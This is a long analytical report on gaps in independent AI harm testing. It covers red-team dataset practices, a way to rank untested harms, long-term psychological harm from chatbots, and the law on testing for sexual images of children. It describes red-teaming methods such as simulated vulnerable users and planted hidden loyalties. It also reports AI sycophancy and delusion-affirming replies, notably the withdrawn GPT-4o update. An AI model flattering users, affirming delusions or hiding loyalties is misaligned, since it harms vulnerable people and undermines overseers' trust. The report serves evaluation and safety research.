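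Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and the study found no third-party evaluations of those conditions. The paper's text describes a gap between developers and third parties in all seven dimensions, but its statistical model shows no clear gap for labour because there were no third-party evaluations to compare.

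The scores measure whether a report describes a test, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could still get 3. Few interviewees came from outside Europe and North America, and the selection favoured well-known models. The researchers left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because these dealt with other subjects, so the study can't show how well anyone tests for weapons or deception. Their search ended in October 2025, before the system cards of 2026. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study. The scoring looks fairly reliable, because two people who independently scored the same 390 items agreed exactly on 85%.

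For a new group, the number of third-party results may be more useful than the averages. Developers report on sensitive content, such as hate speech, more often than on any other dimension, and outsiders had already produced 1,388 results on it, so another general test of offensive text would add little. Privacy looks like a better choice, because few developers report on it and outsiders have tested it much less.

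### Who decides what counts as harm

Whether a cell is really filled depends on how someone defined the harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets of red-team prompts. Ten had reused existing datasets and mostly kept those datasets' definitions of harm. One interviewee chose mainly prompts about illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another's team, building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. These choices are defensible, but people who download the finished datasets may not know about them.

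A large number of prompts can also give a false impression of coverage. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most were rewordings of the same action. Automatic filters can narrow a dataset further. Another interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out harmful prompts, then kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked the replies to it as harmful. If neither company's tool recognises a type of harm, a dataset built this way will leave out prompts about it.

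The 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed all had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from another field. Nineteen tested only single messages and replies. The researchers often found that nobody had asked who was at risk, so the datasets didn't distinguish a 13-year-old user from a 40-year-old one. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so these findings apply better to academic datasets than to company red teams.

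CSET notes that a company's predictions about how its model will affect the world shape who joins the red team and which scenarios they test. Those predictions may be poor if the team rarely meets the people who use the product. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how red teams work inside organisations, found that red teamers often lack this contact.

An independent group can do better by asking specialists and affected people to define the harm before anyone writes a prompt. For dangerous diet advice, these would be dietitians, doctors and people who have recovered from eating disorders. The group also has to decide whether to fix its categories in advance. One interviewee in the dataset study started with 22 categories, which made the testing systematic but could have led his team to overlook unexpected harms. Another read real conversations and sorted them into six types of risk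 afterwards, which can reveal new harms but depends more on the reader's judgement. A sensible compromise is a fixed list with an "other" category, with two people reading everything put in that category.

### Why the gaps persist

Concern about reputation leads companies to test some harms heavily and avoid others. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that offensive content gets a lot of attention because corporate customers worry about embarrassment. But reporting on bias or energy use can itself embarrass a company. One interviewee said their company played down its work on bias because of the political climate, and another said companies stayed silent about the environment to avoid looking bad. Outside demand also matters, since evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Independent groups have no product to protect,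 and *Organization Matters* notes that they are often freer to speak up than internal teams.

The law and companies' terms of use prevent other tests. Testers who try to make a system produce sexual images of children risk committing a crime themselves. Companies' terms can also block research on less sensitive subjects. One of the people in the dataset study said that OpenAI had banned his laboratory from its API after flagging its red-team research as a violation of the terms.

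Some damage is too slow or too widely spread for ordinary tests to find. If a user comes to depend on a chatbot over six months, a grader may not mark any single reply as harmful. The same is true if a system gives slightly worse job advice to millions of people with foreign names. Incident databases probably miss many of these cases too, because people are more likely to report a sudden event than a gradual change.

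For other harms, nobody has a good method yet. Reuel and colleagues think this partly explains why developers report so little on privacy and labour. Methods can fall short even for heavily tested harms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises usually stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what people could do without AI. A model that explains how to pick a lock may add nothing to what a web search provides. To find out, researchers could give the same task to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare how well they do.

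A funder should work out why a gap in testing exists before trying to fill it, because money can pay to develop a missing method but can't make an illegal test legal.

### Harms that only company records can show

Probing a system can show how it behaves, including whether it insults people, gives worse answers in Swahili or reveals someone's address. But testers can't use probing to find out how much electricity the developer used to train the system or how much it paid the people who labelled the data, because the chatbot's answers to those questions wouldn't be evidence.

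Outsiders can sometimes assess part of AI's environmental and labour harms. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly published model and measure how much power it uses to answer questions. The power used in training is harder to assess, especially for a closed model. Emissions also depend on where the data centre gets its electricity, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers would not even disclose a data centre's zip code. Journalists and unions can interview content moderators about their pay and mental health, but only the company can say how many people it employs for this work, directly or through contractors, and in which countries.

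Assessing some harms requires evidence from both outside testers and the developer. Researchers probed ChatGPT and showed that it could reveal its training data, but only OpenAI could say how much personal information the company had collected.

The grid should therefore note what evidence would fill each cell. Where the evidence is in company records, hiring red teamers would waste money. A group could instead ask developers the same written questions every year and publish their answers and refusals, or persuade a government to require the figures before it buys an AI product. Reuel and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure and standard reporting templates, which would also make companies' answers easier to compare.

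### Ranking the gaps

Even a short list of harms will produce more empty cells than a group can afford to test. One way to rank them is to give each a score:

score = severity × people exposed × share untested × chance of changing a decision ÷ cost

**Severity** is the average harm to each person exposed. It needs a scale on which 10 is ten times as bad as 1, or multiplying by it is meaningless. Days of healthy life lost is one possibility, though it measures illness better than humiliation. Testers have little work to copy. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

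**People exposed** is the number of people who will encounter the harm in a year. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests of a given type that a model does not refuse by the share of real requests that are of that type. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real queries, so about one in 91,000 of all queries would be a self-harm request that it did not refuse. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of queries, so the equivalent figure is about one in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own formula.) Exposure differs by a factor of about 800, even though the refusal rates look similar. Severity has to be a separate number because much sexual content is legal and does no harm to the adults who ask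 for it, while one bad reply about self-harm could contribute to a death.

**The share untested** comes from the grid. **The chance of changing a decision** is harder to estimate, and the group should start by naming the decision and the person who would make it. For example, a company might delay a release, or a school might stop using a chatbot. The estimate for releases should probably be low, since none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led a developer to withhold its model. The chance may be higher where lawmakers are already interested, and CSET suggests that rules to protect children or restrict particular kinds of content may be politically easier to pass than broad AI regulation. **Cost** should include salaries, specialists, model use and support for the testers.

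The following example uses invented numbers throughout:

| Harm | Days of healthy life lost per person | People exposed per year | Share untested | Chance of changing a decision | Cost | Score per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous diet advice to teenagers | 10 | 20,000 | 60% | 30% | $100,000 | 360 |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | 30 | 50,000 | 80% | 20% | $1,000,000 | 240 |
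| Help with a biological weapon | 10,000 | 100 | 30% | 10% | $500,000 | 60 |
| Offensive text | 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 10% | 5% | $50,000 | 10 |

The scores are only for comparing projects. They do not predict how many days of healthy life a test would save, because a changed decision rarely removes a harm completely. Offensive text reaches by far the most people but ranks last, because each case does little damage and others have already tested for it. Emotional dependence causes the most harm in total, but studying it is expensive. Its score is so close to that of diet advice that a funder could treat the two as equal and choose the one its staff know more about.

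The figure for biological weapons, 100 people, is the least certain. It comes from assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the score would rise to 600 and the harm would move from third place to first. Nobody knows the true chance well enough to rule out either number. A group should therefore repeat the calculation with high and low estimates, and be suspicious of any ranking that depends on one guess. It may be best to first fund a small study to improve a guess that matters this much.

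### Catastrophic misuse or neglected social harms

People who plan independent testing disagree about how much of it should cover catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and how much should cover the social harms that companies neglect. They disagree partly because their aims differ. CSET observes that commercial developers may care mostly about product safety, while organisations concerned with national security look for harm to whole societies.

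The main argument for joining the work on catastrophic misuse is that a single successful attack could kill more people than many ordinary product faults combined, and nobody could reverse the damage. Outside checks can also be limited. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra, and another competent team might find something it had no time to look for.

The argument against this work is that a typical independent group would add little to it. The work requires biologists, secure computers and often access to a model without its safeguards. The group might also be unable to publish its findings, which would remove much of the benefit of independence. Governments have testers with security clearance, and the audits in the FRONTIER Act would cover catastrophic risk. Those audits would not cover dangerous diet advice from a chatbot, which any group with a few accounts and good advisers can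 test for.

Supporters of work on catastrophic misuse can reply that not all funding for outside testing goes to this problem. METR's $71 million, for instance, is mostly for studying autonomous AI, not biology. They can also point out that a harm companies neglect may still get plenty of attention from others, as bias does. And a careful study of a social harm will achieve little if the company ignores the findings and no regulator has the power to act.

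A funder needs to know what one more group would add, though much of this dispute is about which harm is worse. For a new group without a secure laboratory, social harms that both companies and outsiders have neglected seem the better choice. Organisations that already have biologists and secure facilities should keep working on weapons, and extra time with each model would probably help them more than new competitors would. If governments lost their access to unreleased models, the case for more independent work on weapons would be much stronger.

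Ordinary university groups can contribute to work on catastrophic misuse without handling dangerous information. They could use harmless laboratory tasks to develop the comparisons that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found missing, and cleared testers could then apply the method to dangerous tasks.

### Four further candidates

Any AI system could **help someone seize political power** by doing work that officials or soldiers might refuse to do. Testers could pose as an official who wants to ignore a court ruling or draw up a list of journalists to arrest. They should repeat each request for different countries, parties and offices, because a model that refuses an opposition leader but helps a president is not neutral.

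A related danger is a hidden loyalty, where someone has secretly trained a model to serve a particular person or organisation. Probing is a weak test for this, because the model could behave normally except in a rare situation that testers are unlikely to think of. Assessors would do better with training records and access to the model's internals. An employee could plant such a loyalty without the company's knowledge, and Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most AI experts fail to consider risks from insiders. Academic labs could study detection safely by planting a harmless loyalty, such as a preference for a fictional company, in an openly published model and asking another team to find it.

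**Market manipulation** might involve a person who uses AI to spread false rumours about a company, or a trading agent that misleads other traders without being told to. An agent told to maximise profit could place large orders that it intends to cancel, so that others think demand is rising. Testers can simulate a market with invented companies and use a program to check the record of orders, which avoids some of the problems with judge models. They should also look for accidental effects such as herding, where agents copy one another. Yu and colleagues mention a benchmark called LLMArena as a rare case in which testing revealed herding. In a real market, herding could move prices even if no agent was trying to manipulate them. Researchers would need trading records from exchanges or regulators to find out whether this already happens.

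**Harm through robots** can occur when a language model turns spoken instructions into movements. According to Prandi and colleagues' summary, the EU's code of practice includes control of physical systems among the abilities developers should assess. A model that refuses to describe an injury might still carry out a series of harmless-sounding steps that cause one, such as picking up a pan of hot oil, turning round and letting go. Testing the language model alone would miss faults in the cameras, motors or connections between them. CSET makes the same point about software, where failures can arise from a model's interactions with other services. A group could start in simulation, then move to a real robot with dummies in place of people. This is the most expensive of these candidates because of the equipment, so an engineering department that already owns a robot is the obvious partner.

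**Harm to animals** is easy to leave out because lists of harms usually start with people. None of the seven dimensions in the study by Reuel and colleagues covers it. Pet owners may ask a chatbot how to treat a sick dog, and farmers may ask about housing or slaughter. Bad advice could cause suffering even if everyone means well, so testers could check how models answer these questions. They could also check whether a model helps someone who openly wants to hurt an animal. These tests would be cheap because they need only the public product and some advice from vets.

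Failure is hard to define because many practices that some people consider cruel are legal and common. Testers could grade replies separately against local law and against veterinary guidance, so that readers who disagree about farming can still use the results. The harm's ranking will depend on how much weight the funder gives to animals compared with people, and the funder should state that weight openly.

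## Psychological harm that builds up over long use

Some harms from chatbots take weeks or months to develop. A user may come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, become more convinced of a delusion that its replies keep affirming, or become more likely to self-harm.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) measured **emotional dependence** by asking people how distressed they felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they needed it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes dependence as attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. By OpenAI's standard, someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and still sees their friends is probably not dependent.

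A **delusion** is a belief that does not change when the evidence is against it. A chatbot can reinforce one by agreeing with it, adding details or claiming to be conscious. The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis", because researchers have not established that chatbots cause the illness.

**Self-harm risk** can rise if a chatbot encourages self-harm, helps plan it, or sympathises for weeks without steering the person towards help.

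All three harms can affect **minors**, who often use chatbots for company. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 13% of US teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and 52% regularly used AI for companionship. It also mentions Sewell Setzer III, 14, who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, who used ChatGPT, both of whom died by suicide. A teenager who depends on a chatbot may miss years of practice at making friends, and their parents may not know. The chatbot may also have to guess whether the user is a child.

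### Why one session is too short

The same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. "Trust your instincts" is ordinary encouragement for a nervous job applicant, but it could seriously harm someone who has stopped sleeping and believes they have a divine mission. A tester who sends a single prompt usually gives the chatbot and the grader no way to tell which kind of person is asking.

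*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that a harm that builds up slowly may not show in any single reply. Long conversations also seem to change how models behave. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

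Many chatbots also carry information from one session to the next. If a user says in March that the neighbours are spying on them, the chatbot may treat this as fact in April. A tester who opens a new account for every conversation would miss this.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in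 GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of its prepared tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

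OpenAI admitted that its release process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the process did not include that work either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison, the company said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

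User ratings are a particularly poor check on this harm because people tend to like being agreed with. A longer trial that relied on the same ratings might have made the update look even better. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. This information comes from OpenAI's own account, which does not establish how many people the update harmed, if any.

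### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 800 million total weekly users that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
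| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. Because the signs are so rare, false alarms could also account for much of the total, as they can with a judge model. OpenAI's detection system would also miss people who hid their symptoms. OpenAI acknowledges both problems and warns that the numbers may change materially.

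Even accurate figures would not measure harm done by ChatGPT, because many of these people would have been in crisis without it, and some may have found it helpful. But by these estimates, a fault that appears only with vulnerable users could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave far fewer bad replies in difficult mental health conversations. Automatic grading found that 92% of its replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on similar conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable replies. This is a smaller improvement, but the two results don't contradict each other because the comparisons used different older models. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published the results. Its *Addendum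 to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such deliberately hard tests do not represent normal use.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of longer use. They asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. That made nine groups of about 109 people each.

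On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups reported a little less dependence on the chatbot than those who typed. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

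The last result attracts the most attention, but it is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot for longer.

Participants in the trial also used chatbots far less than people in the worst cases. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and exchanged roughly 300 messages each. The 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, all of whom reported psychological harm or had relatives who did, averaged more than 20,000 messages. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 would include fewer than one such person on average. The trial is useful evidence about mild effects on ordinary users, but it could not have shown whether chatbots make delusions worse.

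A companion study of heavier use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users would hide most of what testers want to find.

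### Tests with simulated users and real logs

Since 2025, independent researchers have tested chatbots by having another AI model play a vulnerable person. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these tests in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. An AI model played each of the 30 resulting profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

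Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Simulated users without a mental health problem got fewer concerning replies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and xAI's Grok 4 the highest. The researchers had told the model playing the user to look for failures, so the scores do not estimate how often real users encounter them.

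Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, tried to make the simulated user more lifelike. They started from 516 published psychotherapy cases and had a model map how each patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. For example, anxiety may stop a patient from talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes them more anxious. A second model then plays the patient according to the map. The researchers tested three chatbots in long conversations with 42 of these simulated patients. GPT-4o showed the highest risk and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest.

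The interface and the date of a test can both change its result. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each, half through the API and half by pasting messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 did slightly worse in ChatGPT. When the researchers repeated a test through the same API two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. Published results should therefore state the interface and the date.

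*DelusionEval* uses real conversations instead of simulated users. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 harmed users. They gave each model the conversation up to a given message, recorded its reply, and moved on to the user's next real message. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. But newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and in the Claude family the larger Opus 4.7 expressed affection or closeness to users more often than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

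GPT-4o's rate of delusion-related behaviour was 50.3% in the test, far below the 86.2% in the original logs, although GPT-4o had written most of the logged replies. Part of the difference arises because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. Part may come from ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which the test lacked. But replaying excerpts could overstate a newer model's rate, because that model might have calmed the conversation down long before it reached the excerpt.

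### A study an independent group could run

A group could combine these methods to study one product over many sessions. Clinicians would first write user profiles, each describing the person's condition, what they want from the chatbot, who else is in their life and what might make them better or worse. Half the profiles could be of teenagers. Some would state their age, and others would only mention homework or a teacher, to test whether the chatbot recognizes that they are teenagers.

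An AI model would then play each user through ten sessions on the same account, with about 20 exchanges in each. It should react to what the chatbot says, so that a good reply can calm the user down. It should also sometimes talk about football or dinner, because most reported cases begin with everyday use. The group would treat the ten sessions as one course and decide in advance what counts as a serious failure, such as agreeing with a delusion in several sessions.

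Suppose the group wants to estimate the share of courses with a serious failure to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If it assumes a failure rate of 50%, which requires the largest sample, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96 courses

This assumes that the courses are independent, which they would not be if the group ran each profile several times. With m runs per profile and a correlation of ρ between them, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many courses. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between repeated runs. At that level, three runs per profile would require 2.5 times as many courses, or 240 courses from 80 profiles. The clinicians would have 16 fewer profiles to write, but the group would have to run 144 more courses. It would do better to write 96 profiles and run each one once. (The 0.75 also reflects differences between chatbots, so the correlation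 for a single chatbot may be lower. A small pilot could check this.)

Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. The group could repeat every course with the chatbot's memory turned off, to find out what memory adds. It could also include users with no particular vulnerability.

| Part of the study | Courses | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users, memory on | 96 | 960 |
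| The same users, memory off | 96 | 960 |
| Users with no particular vulnerability, memory on | 24 | 240 |
| Total | 216 | 2,160 |

Results for the 48 teenagers alone would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a group that cares mainly about minors should make all 96 users teenagers.

The whole study involves about 43,000 exchanges. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants pasted 560 into ChatGPT by hand, so this group would need to automate the work, ideally with the company's permission. Using the API would be easier but would leave out the product's memory. If the company refused permission, the group could run most of the study through the API with its own memory system, and do ten courses by hand as a check. At two minutes per exchange, those ten would take about 67 hours.

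A judge model can grade every conversation, but clinicians should read a sample of complete courses, because the harm may not be visible in one session. Two clinicians could each read 20 courses that the judge had flagged and 20 that it had not. At ten minutes per conversation, this would take 133 hours and cost about $13,000 at the $100 an hour that GPT-4's expert testers received. If the clinicians found no failures in the 20 unflagged courses, the judge could still be missing failures in up to 14% of such courses. The budget should also cover support for the clinicians, because the material is distressing.

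Finally, the group would compare its results with logs from real users who had agreed to share them. It could check whether the simulated users wrote messages of similar length, returned as often and changed their minds as easily, and whether the chatbot failed in the same ways. If the logs contained many romantic conversations and the simulations almost none, the clinicians would need to revise the profiles.

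### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Clinicians mostly find simulated users believable over short stretches. In a study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians judged that 44% of exchanges read as genuine and another 36% were broadly plausible. In *SimAI*, 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients for 15 minutes each and rated their authenticity at 4.60 out of 5. One praised a severely depressed patient who gave exhausted answers such as "Numb". But the patients scored 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best rival system.

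Simulating one believable message is easier than simulating a believable month of conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) has its simulated users express their first delusional ideas at exchanges four to six and hold them firmly by exchanges seven to nine, but real cases tend to develop gradually. Li and colleagues state that professional ratings do not show that their simulated patients' psychology matches real people's, and they call for comparisons with long-term data.

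Even with better simulation, these tests can measure only how the chatbot behaves, because a simulated user can't become lonelier or be hurt. If a chatbot tells a simulated teenager to hide their suicidal thoughts from their parents, the company should still fix it without waiting for a real child to be harmed. But a group should report that the chatbot agreed with the delusion in 30 of 96 courses, not that it made 30 people ill.

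### Testing with people at risk

No ethics board should allow researchers to give a suicidal person a chatbot they expect to make that person worse. The safest alternative is to study conversations that have already happened. Moore and colleagues got ethics approval to collect chat logs through a survey, and received others from the Human Line Project, a support organisation that had removed identifying details with the users' consent.

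Logs still need careful handling because they may contain names, medical histories and the secrets of friends who never agreed to take part. For *DelusionEval*, software removed identifying details and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. The team did not release the longer conversations because it could not reliably anonymize them.

Researchers could also test added protections on volunteers, randomly giving some the ordinary product and others a version with reminders to take breaks, or with memory turned off. Nobody would get a chatbot expected to be worse than the one they already used. A clinician would need to be on call, and the researchers should agree in advance when to remove someone from the trial and how to get them help.

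Researchers studying minors would normally need permission from both the child and a parent. This protects children, but teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents are unlikely to join, and they may be the ones most at risk. Anonymous surveys could reach some of these teenagers, and simulated teenagers can stand in for some of the others.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night because they can't sleep, and their chat log would look much like that of someone whom the chatbot had made ill. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected can't show whether the chatbot caused the illness, because everyone in the study had reported harm. In those logs, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, but nobody knows the rate for similar users who came to no harm.

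Stronger evidence would come from changes that users did not choose. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update, it changed the chatbot for a huge number of people within two days. The company could compare signs of crisis before, during and after the update. Because the update lasted less than a week, this comparison might reveal only quick effects. A more agreeable chatbot might also make people more willing to mention problems they already had. A staggered release, in which randomly chosen users got a new model a month later than others, would provide much better evidence. Only the company could run it, but an embedded assessor could check the analysis.

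Testers can report dangerous replies without waiting for this evidence. Proof of cause matters more for estimating how much illness chatbots cause and deciding whether to restrict them for whole groups of people.

### What companies test now, and what is missing

Companies test for these harms more than they did in early 2025. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, and reports results on both for GPT-6 Astra. It has also tested long conversations about suicide and says its models stayed over 95% reliable in them. Anthropic has used a method like the one in *DelusionEval*, in which a model continues an existing conversation. Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18.

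As of late 2026, the largest remaining gap is that none of the independent tests with simulated users or real logs followed one user through many separate sessions on a product that remembered them. Minors are another gap, since the profiles in the largest simulated test varied by vulnerability and intent but not by age, and participants in the four-week trial were 40 on average. Most of the research also covers general chatbots rather than companion apps, although people in that trial who had previously used companion apps were more dependent by the end.

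Languages other than English have also had little attention. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and Moore and colleagues left out non-English logs. Outsiders still can't check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis, because only the company has the conversations. Its November 2026 agreements with outside assessors deal mainly with deception, monitoring and training, so they are unlikely to make such checks possible.

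## Sexual images of real people and of children

Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children is much harder than studying emotional dependence. To study dependence without hurting anyone, researchers can have an AI model play a lonely teenager. But making a sexual image of a child can be a crime even if the tester deletes it at once and only wanted to report the fault.

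US law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual picture of someone who did not agree to it, including a fake made from an ordinary photo. Offenders use AI to blackmail children with fake nudes and to make new images of children whose abuse images have already circulated online. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety non-profit Thorn, cites a survey in which 1 in 17 US teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

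The main US hotline, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, received over 440,000 reports of AI-generated material linked to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, had received 426 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2025 as of November, up from 199 in 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Hotlines count only what people and companies report or their own staff find, so neither figure shows how much material exists.

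### What a good-faith tester may lawfully do

Kale and colleagues set out who may do what with CSAM, mainly under US law:

| | Members of the public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View or hold it | No | In rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use digital fingerprints (hashes) of known images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on it | No | In rare cases | Yes | Yes |
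| Generate it with AI | No | No | No | Yes |

An independent testing group is in the same position as any member of the public, so it cannot do any of these things. The police could lawfully test a model by generating images, but Kale and colleagues note that the police may lack the money or technical skill to do so.

In theory, **US law** permits some of this testing. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, summarises her conclusion that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not, for example, faked pornography of real teenage girls. A tester can't rely on this distinction, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will draw. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possession, but a state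 exemption gives no protection from stricter federal law.

Testers have more freedom with images of adults than with images of children. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, and many states have their own laws. A tester who uses photos of adult volunteers has their consent and no reason to publish the results.

In **the United Kingdom**, it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute child abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of making or possessing a tool designed to create them, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence matters to any group that wants to examine the modified models that offenders share. The accused would have a defence if they proved that their purpose was to prevent or investigate crime. The section was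 not yet in force in August 2026.

The legal problem in Britain also applies to testing for sexual images of adults. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government told Parliament that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested AI for CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Using volunteers should remove most of the risk for intimate images, but a British group would still need legal advice first.

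In **the European Union**, criminal law is largely national, so a tester may need legal advice in each country. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, finds no criminal safe harbour for those who provide AI models, including researchers. The National Law Review reported in July that an EU-wide ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material starts on 2 December 2026 under the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on AI. The ban gives independent testers more reason to check what image generators will produce, but it does not by itself protect them if they produce a banned image while testing.

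### Britain's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025, the UK government announced that it would let authorised bodies test AI models for these images. It named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The memorandum refers more broadly to organisations with "a legitimate need" to test or investigate the technology, and also allows for testers inside government departments. A university laboratory could therefore qualify in principle, although the announcement did not mention universities.

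Under the measure, ministers first make regulations that create a defence to the relevant crimes, and both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers without going back to Parliament. The defence can cover tests of ordinary products as well as tools built for abuse. Lord Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, confirmed in a letter that it also extends to extreme pornography and non-consensual images of adults.

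Ministers can attach conditions to each authorisation and change, suspend or withdraw it. The regulations may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, and may charge testers fees to cover the scheme's cost. High fees would favour companies over charities. The government left the technical conditions until later because it expects AI to change quickly, so a group can't yet budget for them from the Act alone.

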